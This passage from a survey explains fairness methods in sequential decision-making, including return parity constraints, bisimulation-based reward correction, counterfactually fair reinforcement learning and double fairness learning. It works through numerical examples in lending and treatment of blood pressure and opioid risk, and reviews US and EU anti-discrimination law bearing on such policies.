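maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) D(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′

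|ρ_A − ρ_B| ≤ ε

where R is the bank's reward, D(s′) is the share of people who start in s′, and P is the transition probability. The equation makes the time spent in each state equal to the inflow from new arrivals and from other states. The inequality is the fairness constraint, in which ρ_A is the average reward per period for applicants in group A. Dividing ρ_A by 1 − γ gives the group's average return.

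Replacing the absolute value with two inequalities makes every line linear in x, so this is a linear programme like the one Dwork and colleagues use for individual fairness. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Limiting ρ to people who start out qualified gives a version of equality of opportunity.

Wen and colleagues prove that there may be no fair policy, and that the best fair policy may have to choose actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose one treatment gives each member of A 8 QALYs and another gives 5, while members of B get 6 whatever the policy does. If ε = 0.5, the policy can't give everyone in A the same treatment, because the gap between the groups would be 2 or 1. The best fair policy gives each member of A the better treatment with probability one half, for an average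 of 6.5. Two identical patients in A can then end up 3 QALYs apart by chance, which would be hard to justify to the one who got the worse treatment.

A fair policy always exists if people's rewards depend only on the action, as when the reward is getting a loan. The bank can ignore everyone's state and approve all applicants with the same probability. A fair policy is not guaranteed to exist in the blood pressure model, because the reward depends on the patient's health as well as her drugs.

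In a simulation of the lending example, Wen and colleagues compared their approach with two that ignore the dynamics. An algorithm that assumed decisions have no effect on applicants learned unfair policies. One that assumed the population could change in the worst possible way at each step learned fair policies that performed poorly. The linear programme works only with a finite number of states and actions. It also assumes that people with the same state and action face the same transition probabilities in every group, so it does not cover cases such as a drug that works less well in one group. For larger problems, Wen and colleagues offer a more general algorithm that may not find the best policy.

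### Constraints that hold during learning

A program that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn by trying actions, and in a live system those actions affect people. Its final policy may be fair even though many of the earlier ones were not. Satija and colleagues designed an algorithm that, with high probability, satisfies the constraint in every episode, and they allow the groups to have different transition probabilities.

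The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each group's rewards and transitions, with a margin of error that shrinks as it collects data. Before using a policy, it calculates the largest plausible gap between the groups' returns by subtracting a low estimate of one group's return from a high estimate of the other's, in both directions. Suppose ε is 1 QALY and a policy's estimated returns are 8.0 for A and 7.4 for B, each with a margin of 0.3. The estimated gap is only 0.6, but the true gap could be 8.3 − 7.1 = 1.2, so the algorithm rules the policy out. Once more data reduce the margins to 0.1, the largest plausible gap is 8.1 − 7.3 = 0.8 and the policy becomes available. Among the available policies, the algorithm picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's return, which promotes exploration.

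At the start there are no data, so any policy could be unfair. The algorithm therefore needs an initial policy that the designer knows to be fair, with a gap ε₀ strictly below ε. It collects data with this policy until the policy's largest plausible gap is at most halfway between ε₀ and ε, and only then considers other policies. If ε is 1 and ε₀ is 0, the threshold is 0.5. If the initial policy is barely fair, the algorithm has little room to explore and its performance guarantee is weaker.

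Satija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no episode violates the constraint. They also prove that the total return lost during learning, compared with always using the best fair policy, grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. In simulated lending with three different mixes of the two groups, their algorithm had almost no violations. A version that treated its current estimates as correct lost very little return but violated the constraint many times.

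Satija and colleagues admit that an initial fair policy is a strong assumption. It is easy to satisfy in lending, where approving every application gives both groups the same number of loans, even if the bank loses money. Medicine has no such simple starting point. In the four-person example, everyone gets the same drug at the same dose and B is still 2 QALYs behind. A designer working on blood pressure would need to start with a policy that already brings the groups' health within ε, and finding one is most of the original problem. They suggest that a program might extract an approximately fair policy from old records, but leave open how this would affect the guarantees.

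They also built neural-network versions for problems too large to solve exactly and tested these on simulated robots with different bodies. In one maze, small agents could take a short cut that was too narrow for agents five times their size. The initial random policy was already unfair because the small agents reached the goal sooner, so the gap was large early on, but training later brought it within the tolerance. The fair algorithms did this partly by delaying the small agents' progress until the large ones had learned the route. Similarly, on the grid with circles and diamonds, the fairness constraint makes the circles take slightly longer paths. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalise the better-performing group, and they warn against using it where that would be inappropriate.

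### Making the groups' states behave alike

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm unconstrained and changes the rewards and observations it learns from. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, base their version on a measure of how differently two states behave. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Since few states match exactly, a bisimulation metric measures how far they are from doing so:

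d(i, j) = |R(i) − R(j)| + γ W(i, j)

Here i and j are the states of two people from different groups, and R is the average reward in each state under the current policy. W is the average distance between the states they may reach next, with those states paired to make the average as small as possible. The definition is circular because W depends on d, but a computer can start from any guess for d and recalculate until d stops changing.

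Suppose a member of A stays forever in a state worth 1 QALY a year, and a member of B stays in one worth 0.8. With γ = 0.97, the distance satisfies d = 0.2 + 0.97d, so d = 6.67. Their returns are 33.33 and 26.67, which also differ by d. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the gap in return between two people is at most d, so a policy under which d is zero gives them equal returns. But two people whose good and bad years come in a different order can have nearly equal returns even when d is large, so bringing d to zero is a stricter goal than return parity.

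Their algorithm, the Bisimulator, starts by collecting data with the current policy and pairing people who rank similarly in their own groups, for example those in the top quarter of each. It pairs by rank because the groups may have few states in common. It then learns a correction to the reward that reduces the difference within pairs. Next it adjusts how the observations change over time. In lending, this means changing how the credit score that the bank sees responds to a repayment or default, while the applicant's actual chance of repaying stays the same. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policy on the corrected rewards and observations, and the cycle repeats. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to a regulator that changes a bank's incentives and leaves it to maximise profit.

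The proof is less reassuring once the program can edit the rewards, because the bound then applies to the corrected returns. A correction that added 0.2 a year to the reward for the member of B would bring d to zero without improving her health. The method helps her only if the correction leads the policy to treat her better, which experiments would have to test.

In the lending experiments, recall is the share of the applicants who would have repaid a loan that received one. The credit gap is the distance between the two groups' final credit score distributions. The baseline is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm.

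| Method | Bank's return | Credit gap | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 3.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| PPO with Satija and colleagues' constraint | 3,440 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| PPO with Bisimulator, rewards only | 3,568 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Bisimulator, rewards and observations | 3,583 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the Bisimulator, the bank lent to every creditworthy applicant in both groups, and its return fell by about 7%. In a harder version, where repayment also depended on a trait the bank could not see, the bank's return was slightly higher with the Bisimulator than with PPO alone. Adjusting both the observations and the rewards was barely better than adjusting the rewards alone. ELBERT-PO, which constrains the rate at which each group benefits, did about as well as the Bisimulator.

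These results are good for the disadvantaged group, but they do not directly test return parity, because neither recall nor the credit gap is a return. A bank that approved every application would also have a recall of 1.00 in both groups, so the recall figures do not show how many loans went to people who then defaulted and lost credit score. The credit gap shrank by about a quarter but was still large.

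In earlier related work, Chi and colleagues trained a shared policy with a penalty on differences in how often each group occupies each state, because their bound on the gap in return depends on those frequencies. On two recommender-system datasets, this closed the gap between groups without reducing performance. The method does not alter the reward, so the objection about corrected rewards does not apply, but it assumes that the groups have approximately the same rewards to begin with.

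### Parity on several tasks

All of these methods compare groups on a single reward, but a policy can satisfy return parity on one measure of success and fail badly on another. Suppose a policy has two tasks, and group A scores 5 on the first and 3 on the second, while group B scores 3 and 5. The totals are equal, but each task has a gap of 2. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* therefore applies the constraint to each task separately. The policy must maximise the total return over all tasks and groups while keeping the largest gap on any task within ε. The learning procedure extends Satija and colleagues' algorithm, and the initial policy must now be fair on every task.

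The experiments include RiverSwim, a small problem in which an agent tries to swim upstream through seven positions. One task rewards it for reaching the far end and the other for swimming past the third position. Although the tasks are very similar, fairness on one did not ensure fairness on the other. When Satija and colleagues' algorithm trained on the first task alone, it kept the gap between groups small on that task but violated the constraint by a wide margin on the second. The multi-task algorithm had no significant violations on either.

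In six further experiments, pairs of simulated robots had to run both forwards and backwards. The experiments compared the multi-task algorithm with a version of Satija and colleagues' method that alternated its constraint between the two tasks. The multi-task algorithm's largest violation was smaller in every experiment, by 17% to 58%. The "groups" were robots such as an ant and a humanoid, so the experiments test how well the algorithm handles constraints, not how it would affect people. Health policy also has several goals to balance across groups. A blood pressure policy could equalise QALYs between groups but leave one with more strokes and the other with more side effects.

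### Fair distributional reinforcement learning

In a 2025 study, Chen and Marrero tried to narrow the gaps between risk groups, which their later boosting method does not address. Their method in that study, fair distributional reinforcement learning, can use groups that the designer supplies, such as race or sex. If the designer supplies none, it groups patients by risk. For each treatment, it ranks patients by their chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke. It then averages each patient's ranks across treatments and uses k-means to divide the patients into three clusters.

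The program sorted patients by risk, but the groups also differ in race, sex and age. The resilient group consists mainly of younger White women with normal blood pressure. The neutral group is middle-aged, with elevated blood pressure and a mix of Black women and White men. The vulnerable group is older, has hypertension and includes many Black men. Sorting people by how well they are likely to do also guarantees a gap between the groups before treatment starts, and some of that gap reflects age.

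For each of the two outer groups, the program builds a representative patient by averaging the transition probabilities and rewards of members near the top and bottom of the group's ranking. In each training episode it picks a patient at random and simulates ten years of treatment. Each year it also simulates one step for the two representatives, from the same state and with the same treatment as the patient. The loss is

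L = −Σ_d m_d log p_d + λ · (−Σ_d r_d log v_d)

The part before λ is the prediction loss used in boosting, with target probabilities m and predictions p. The part after λ is the fairness penalty, which compares the target distributions of the resilient representative, r, and the vulnerable representative, v. The penalty does not include the neutral group.

The penalty is a cross-entropy, which is an imperfect measure of inequality because it also depends on how uncertain the returns are. If each representative has an equal chance of 6 or 10 QALYs, their prospects are identical but the penalty is 0.69. If the resilient one is certain to get 10 and the vulnerable one has a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 6, the penalty falls to 0.51. The program can therefore lower the penalty by making the resilient group's returns more certain, even if the groups become less equal.

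It is also unclear how the penalty affects the policy. Ordinary distributional learning holds the targets fixed while it adjusts the predictions. If Chen and Marrero's program did the same, a penalty that involves only targets would not affect the network, so the program presumably lets the targets change too.

Chen and Marrero ran 10,000 episodes. The table gives average returns in QALYs, out of a possible 10, and the average gap between pairs of groups.

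| Method | λ | Resilient | Neutral | Vulnerable | Overall return | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 9.74 | 7.93 | 5.11 | 7.59 | 3.09 |
| Fair distributional | 0.10 | 9.18 | 8.01 | 5.29 | 7.49 | 2.59 |
| Fair distributional | 0.25 | 9.01 | 7.66 | 5.56 | 7.41 | 2.30 |
| Fair distributional | 0.50 | 8.40 | 7.54 | 5.84 | 7.26 | 1.71 |
| Fair distributional | 0.75 | 8.01 | 7.34 | 6.19 | 7.18 | 1.21 |
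| Q-learning | – | 9.24 | 7.50 | 5.32 | 7.35 | 2.61 |

Without a penalty, the resilient group is 1.81 QALYs ahead of the neutral group, which is 2.82 ahead of the vulnerable group, so the resilient group is 4.63 ahead of the vulnerable group. The mean of these three differences is 9.26/3 = 3.09, as in the table. Chen and Marrero's printed formula counts each pair twice, which would give 6.17, but they evidently counted each pair once.

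With three groups, this measure is two thirds of the difference between the best-off and worst-off groups, because the middle group's differences from the other two add up to the difference between them. At λ = 0.75, for example, the measure is two thirds of 8.01 − 6.19, or 1.21. The neutral group's result could be anywhere between those of the other two groups without changing the measured gap.

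As λ rises from 0 to 0.75, the average gap falls by 61% and the overall return by about 5%. Chen and Marrero say the returns of the neutral and vulnerable groups show "marked improvements". This is true for the vulnerable group at the higher values of λ. The neutral group gains only at λ = 0.10, by 0.08 QALYs, and at λ = 0.75 it has lost 0.59. Chen and Marrero also report that all three groups do drastically worse when λ is too large, but the vulnerable group's return is still rising at the largest value in the table.

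Small differences between rows may be due to chance, since the table has no standard errors. Q-learning, which has no fairness penalty, produced almost the same gap as λ = 0.10. Current clinical guidelines produced an even smaller gap but far lower returns for every group, so a small gap is not evidence of a good policy.

### Where the smaller gap comes from

At λ = 0.75, the gap between the resilient and vulnerable groups is 2.81 QALYs smaller than without a penalty, because the vulnerable group gains 1.08 QALYs and the resilient group loses 1.73. The resilient and neutral groups together lose a little over 2 QALYs for each one that the vulnerable group gains.

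The blood pressure model does not force this trade-off, because the groups do not compete for drugs. As with boosting, a penalty cannot raise the best return a patient could attain. If the reported returns are accurate, the gain of 1.08 QALYs therefore means that the unpenalised program had not found good treatments for vulnerable patients, perhaps because one network had to learn about all three groups at once.

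A designer could then give each group the policy that works best for it. Resilient patients would follow the policy from λ = 0, neutral patients the one from λ = 0.10 and vulnerable patients the one from λ = 0.75. The groups would average 9.74, 8.01 and 6.19 QALYs, for an overall return of 7.98 and an average gap of 2.37. Both figures are better than those without a penalty, and no group does worse. With the policies in the table, the only way to reduce the gap from 2.37 to 1.21 is to lower the resilient group's return from 9.74 to 8.01, which doesn't help the vulnerable group.

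## The view that the protected attribute should not affect the decision

To achieve return parity, a designer may have to use different treatment rules for two groups. Many people object because they think a patient's race or sex should not affect which treatment she gets, regardless of the effect on group averages.

### Leaving the attribute out

The simplest way to act on this view is to remove the attribute from the state, an approach known as unawareness. A blood pressure policy without race among its inputs has to give the same drugs to two patients whose records differ only in race. But other variables in the records can act as proxies for the attribute, as Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024) warn in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) imagine that unemployed women gain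 more from vocational training and unemployed men from computer courses. The policy that maximises employment then sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. If its inputs include previous occupation but not sex, it may produce nearly the same split.

A proxy can also hide a patient's needs. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. Suppose a policy offers a call with a counsellor to anyone who reports pain of at least 6 out of 10. Two patients are in equal pain, but one reports 6.5 and the other, who is Hispanic, reports 5.5. Only the first gets the call, even though the policy does not take ethnicity as an input.

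Repeated decisions make the problem worse. Next week's pain depends partly on this week's call, so the second patient's state will reflect both how she reports pain and the help she missed. By week 12 her state depends partly on eleven earlier decisions, and her ethnicity may have influenced each of them through the reported score, even if it was deleted from the records.

The benefit of unawareness varies a lot between datasets. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) measures the treatment gap between two groups as half the sum of the absolute differences in their chances of getting each treatment. The gap is 0 if the chances are equal and 1 if the groups never get the same treatment. In a stroke trial with 19,435 patients and four combinations of aspirin and heparin, the protected attribute was whether the patient lived in a rich country. Removing it reduced the gap from 0.22 to 0.08 under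 one learning method. In data from a marketing campaign, removing the protected attribute reduced the gap only from 0.50 to 0.48. In data on a heart procedure, where the attribute was type of medical insurance, the gap rose slightly under two methods, but chance could explain the increases.

All of these were one-off decisions. *FairITR* also describes an alternative to deleting the attribute, in which a second neural network is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's internal representation, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. In the stroke data, this method reduced the gap to 0.04 and had the highest estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months of any method.

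### Equal treatment rates at every step

A designer can also require equal treatment rates directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* imposes this requirement at every step h:

P(aₕ = 1 | group A) = P(aₕ = 1 | group B)

where a = 1 is the favourable decision, such as a loan. A second version requires equality of opportunity at every step. The policy itself sees only features such as a credit score, but the training data include who was qualified, for example who would have repaid.

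The paper's algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities by counting, and adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It then searches for the best policy whose estimated gap at each step is within an allowance that shrinks as data accumulate. Because the policy does not take qualification as an input, the constraints are quadratic, which makes the problem much harder to solve than Wen and colleagues' linear programme. The bounds on lost reward and on unfairness shrink roughly with the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. Early policies can therefore be quite unfair, unlike those of Satija and colleagues' algorithm.

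The proof assumes that the probability of moving from any state to any other is above some positive minimum. This is a reasonable approximation for credit scores, but it fails in the blood pressure model, where a patient cannot move from "dead" to "healthy". The experiment used credit scores of White and Black Americans, with eight lending decisions per episode and a lender whose gains and losses differed sharply by group. For a given reward to the lender, the constrained policies had smaller gaps than policies trained with a fairness penalty.

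Equalising acceptance rates is an odd way to keep the protected attribute out of the decision, because these policies use a separate rule for each group. To equalise the rates, the lender may require a higher score from one group than from the other. Equal rates also do not ensure that the right people in each group get the loans, an objection Dwork and colleagues made to statistical parity.

### The same decision in a counterfactual world

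Counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals. It asks whether a person would have received the same decision if her protected attribute had been different. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 for single predictions, and Wang and colleagues extended it to sequences. Their definition requires that

P(Aₜ(z′) = a | hₜ) = P(Aₜ(z) = a | hₜ)

for every action a and every possible value z′ of the attribute. Here hₜ is the patient's history up to time t, z is her actual attribute, and Aₜ(z′) is the action the policy would choose for her if the attribute were z′. The comparison holds fixed whatever else makes her differ from other people with the same attribute, such as an unusually bad week.

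The definition also holds her past treatments fixed. If the policy unfairly denied her counselling in week 3, the definition takes that as given in week 4 and requires only that the new decision be fair. Wang and colleagues also formulate a stricter definition, which requires the same decision whatever past treatments she might have had. A policy would then have to make up for earlier unfairness, and the highest return it could achieve would be lower.

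A policy satisfies the main definition if it bases its decisions on the states the patient would have been in under each value of the attribute. Suppose the Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 would have reported 6.5 if she were not Hispanic, so her pair of states is (5.5, 6.5). The non-Hispanic patient who reports 6.5 has the same pair, so the policy must treat them alike.

Wang and colleagues prove that when the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, some stationary policy of this kind does as well as any that uses the pairs, rewards and treatments from every earlier week. A stationary policy looks only at the current pair and applies the same rule every week, so it is much simpler than one that uses the whole history. This matters in small studies because the program can pool the weeks. With 207 patients and 12 weeks, it can learn one rule from about 2,500 decisions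 instead of twelve rules from 207 decisions each.

Nobody observes the counterfactual state, so the program has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues do this by preprocessing the data, before an ordinary learning algorithm sees them. For the first week the estimate is

ŝ₁(z′) = s₁ − m(z) + m(z′)

where s₁ is the patient's actual state and m(z) is the average first state of people with attribute z. For later weeks it is

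ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′)

where μ is the average next state that a fitted model predicts from the previous state, the treatment and the attribute.

Suppose Hispanic patients report an average pain score of 5 in the first week and other patients report 6. A Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 is 0.5 above her group's average, so her counterfactual score is 6.5. Suppose also that, after a recorded call, a score of s leads on average to 0.8s + 1 for Hispanic patients and 0.8s + 1.4 for others. The model predicts 5.4 for her second week, but she reports 5.9, again 0.5 higher. Her counterfactual score is now 0.8 × 6.5 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 7.1. The difference between her actual and counterfactual scores has grown from 1.0 to 1.2, so the program has to work forward from the first week instead of making the same correction every time.

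The program corrects the rewards in the same way and averages them over the values of the attribute, weighted by each group's share of the population. This step is necessary for the proof that the policy achieves the highest return, but not for fairness.

The method assumes that noise is additive. In the example, the program carries the patient's extra 0.5 over to the counterfactual world unchanged, as if whatever made her week unusual would have added the same amount regardless of her ethnicity. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and what happened next. Bearth and colleagues avoid causal assumptions of this kind. They adjust the data so that treatments are statistically independent of the protected attributes. Anyone can check this independence from records, whereas no record could confirm what a patient would have reported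 if her ethnicity had been different. Bearth and colleagues accept, however, that their adjustment addresses only the observable side of unfairness.

Another consequence is that the program has to know the patient's ethnicity. In the first week, a Hispanic patient who reports 6 has the pair (6, 7), while a non-Hispanic patient who reports 6 has the pair (5, 6). The policy may therefore offer a counsellor only to the Hispanic patient, although both gave the same answer. Supporters of unawareness would call that discrimination, whereas supporters of counterfactual fairness would say it corrects a misleading score.

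### Counselling for patients at risk from opioids

Wang and colleagues applied their method to data from PowerED, a trial of support for patients at risk of opioid-related harms such as overdose or addiction. Counsellors' time was scarce, so each week a reinforcement learning program chose between an automated call of less than 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. The data cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. The state is the patient's pain and how much it interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus a weekly score for self-reported risky opioid use.

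They compared the method with a "full" policy that takes the protected attribute as input, an "unaware" policy that does not, and a policy that picks calls at random. They measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would change if the patient's attribute changed, and value as the estimated discounted return.

| Measure | Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
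| Unfairness | Full | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Unfairness | Unaware | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Unfairness | Counterfactually fair | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Unfairness | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Value | Full | 57.09 | 57.29 | 57.20 | 56.87 |
| Value | Unaware | 57.01 | 57.21 | 56.96 | 57.00 |
| Value | Counterfactually fair | 57.05 | 57.11 | 56.95 | 56.93 |
| Value | Random | 56.61 | 56.66 | 56.53 | 56.54 |

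Under the full policy, changing a patient's sex would change 61% of the weekly decisions about that patient. This policy gave more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic or male patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method makes access to counsellors much fairer without a significant loss of benefit to the population.

That conclusion holds against the full policy, but the trial's program did not use the protected attributes, so the unaware policy is the more relevant baseline. The improvement over the unaware policy is between 1 and 5 percentage points. Deleting the attribute removes most of the unfairness, at least in these data, where the state contains only two pain scores.

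The values are even less informative. The full policy beats random choice by at most 0.67, or about 1%, and the results vary by 0.2 to 0.5 between runs. For ethnicity, the full policy does worse than the unaware one. A policy that sees ethnicity can always ignore it, so the full policy would do at least as well if the program had found the best policy in each case. With about 41 patients in each validation set, the study can barely show that the choice of call matters, so it cannot show that fairness does not reduce performance.

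The unfairness measure has weaknesses too. It counts a switch between two automated calls as heavily as the loss of a call with a counsellor. Computing it also requires knowing what the policy would have done in the counterfactual world, which Wang and colleagues simulated with a model trained on the same small dataset.

In simulations where the true counterfactuals were known, the method became fairer as the number of patients grew, and it stayed fairer than unawareness when the attribute influenced the state more strongly. But it earned less reward than the full policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that a designer who finds this loss of reward too large could mix the two policies.

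### When the noise is not additive

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace the additive-noise assumption with a weaker one. They assume only that a patient with more of the unexplained part of the week always has a higher score than an otherwise identical patient with less. Under this assumption, a patient's score would be at the same percentile in the counterfactual world as in the actual one.

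Suppose first-week pain scores follow a bell curve in both groups. Hispanic patients have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and other patients have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. A Hispanic patient who reports 5.5 is at the 84th percentile of her group. The additive method gives her a counterfactual score of 6.5, while matching percentiles gives her 7, the 84th percentile of the other group. In later weeks, the program matches percentiles among patients with the same previous state and treatment, using the patient's counterfactual state from the week before.

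In simulations with non-additive noise, distribution mapping was fairer than every other method except random choice. The additive method earned less reward than distribution mapping and gave erratic results, while the full and unaware policies earned more. When the noise was additive, the two preprocessing methods performed about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues then reanalysed the PowerED data. The table shows the share of decisions that would change with the attribute.

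| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Unaware | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Additive method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Distribution mapping | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Distribution mapping did best on education and ethnicity, tied with the additive method on age, and did worse than unawareness on sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may be unrelated to the pain scores, in which case deleting it removes nearly all the unfairness and further correction only adds estimation error. A designer could therefore check how well the state predicts the attribute before choosing a method.

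The gains on education and ethnicity may be overstated, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the counterfactual states in this comparison with distribution mapping, the method being tested. If the method's assumptions are wrong, those estimates are wrong too. The assumptions could fail if several unexplained factors affect the same score, since the method allows for only one. The method also needs separate models for each variable in the state, which becomes laborious when there are many. It does not yet handle limits on resources, such as the limited counsellor time that led PowerED to use reinforcement learning.

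### Equal treatment with unequal benefit

The main objection to this view is that the same treatment can benefit people unequally, as in the four-person example. If the drug works less well for group B, a policy that must ignore group membership cannot offer group B a better drug.

Frauen and colleagues consider a policy chosen to make the worse-off group do as well as possible. If the policy can use the protected attribute and treatments are not scarce, giving each person whatever works best for them is also best for the worse-off group, so prioritizing that group changes nothing. But if the attribute must not affect the decision, the same rule has to serve both groups, and what helps one may harm the other.

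Bian and colleagues designed double fairness learning to make both actions and outcomes fair. They measure action unfairness as the average squared difference between the groups' chances of getting a treatment, and outcome unfairness as the average squared difference between their expected outcomes. Both measures compare people whose other recorded features are the same. Another version compares each person with her own estimated counterfactual.

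With two treatments, both measures can be zero only if neither group does better than the other under both treatments, which is a demanding condition. Suppose patients who are alike except for their group get the following returns in QALYs.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 | 6 |
| Group B | 7 | 8 |

If everyone has a 50% chance of each treatment, both groups average 7.5 QALYs, so actions and outcomes are equal across groups. Bian and colleagues prove that at most one such policy exists. If group B instead got 5 QALYs from treatment 2, group A would do better under both treatments, and no shared rule could make the outcomes equal. Even where a doubly fair policy exists, it may be a bad one. In this example, both groups would do better if A got treatment 1 and B got treatment 2, which would yield 9 and 8 QALYs.

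When no policy is perfectly fair, Bian and colleagues look for policies where neither action unfairness nor outcome unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other. Among these, they pick the one with the highest value. Minimising a weighted sum of the two measures can miss some of the candidates. For example, if three policies have action and outcome unfairness of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5), none is at least as fair as another on both measures, but no choice of weights gives the second policy the lowest sum. Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted measures, which can find the second policy.

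They tested the method on two datasets with sex as the protected attribute. The first covers 18,276 Belgian car insurance customers, whom the policy classifies as low or high risk. The second covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they later worked in a start-up. The policy with no fairness requirement is the most profitable or effective.

| Data | Policy | Value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
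|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | No fairness requirement | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Insurance | Fair actions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Insurance | Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Insurance | Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Programme | No fairness requirement | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Programme | Fair actions only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Programme | Fair outcomes only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
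| Programme | Double fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

In the insurance data, fair actions alone removed about two thirds of the measured outcome unfairness, and double fairness removed more with a slightly smaller loss of performance. However, the dataset has no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that includes an adjustment for gender. Part of the unfairness that the method removed therefore came from that adjustment.

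In the entrepreneurship results, oddly, the policy with fair actions only is fairer than the double fairness policy on both measures, so the double fairness policy should not have been a candidate. It probably became one because the algorithm allows slack for estimation error, which in a small dataset can let in policies well short of the fairest. The double fairness policy's higher value, 0.22 against 0.15, came from giving up some fairness. Action unfairness is a squared measure, so a value of 0.09 corresponds to a typical difference of 30 percentage points between the admission chances of a man and a woman with the same record.

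In the programme, the conflict appeared only when Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179. Without a cap, the best policy was to admit everyone, which is perfectly fair in its actions. Both datasets involve a single decision per person, so it remains unknown how well the method would work when an action changes later states.

### Race and sex in treatment policies under the law

In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under this section in the Federal Register (2024) that covers "patient care decision support tools", which it defines as any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions. This definition would include a learned treatment policy.

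*45 C.F.R. § 92.210* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another attribute listed in the rule, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025), the provision took effect on 1 May 2025. It was still in the Code in February 2026.

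The provision does not ban race or sex as an input, but a hospital must identify any tool that uses either and reduce its risks. This would include a counterfactually fair policy, which needs the attribute to estimate counterfactual states. An unaware policy that relies on proxies may not be covered by the duty to identify tools, since none of its inputs directly measures race, though the general ban on discrimination still applies.

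Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In 2026, HHS issued a rule that removed disparate impact, or unequal effects, as a basis for finding such discrimination (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A hospital whose policy ignores race therefore faces less risk of HHS action under Title VI if one racial group ends up in worse health. The rule does not reduce the risk for a hospital that uses race to close the gap, because disparate treatment remains unlawful. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and section 1557 in its admissions. The admissions case does not settle whether a prescribing policy may take race into account.

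Public hospitals must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Courts allow a government to classify people by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and they apply a less strict test to classifications by sex.

European Union law gives more weight to effects. The Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) covers healthcare and prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A policy that ignores ethnicity can therefore be unlawful.

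Directive 2004/113/EC sets similar rules for sex discrimination in goods and services. Under its preamble, differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination, because the patients are not in comparable situations. A policy that prescribes differently to women because a drug affects them differently would fit that description. The race directive has no such passage, though it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin.

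## The view that equality must not make anyone worse off

Return parity and counterfactual fairness both compare people with one another, so a policy can meet either standard and still serve everyone badly. In the opioid data, the random policy was perfectly fair by the counterfactual measure but had the lowest value. Worse, return parity allows a designer to close a gap by harming the better-off group, which is called levelling down.

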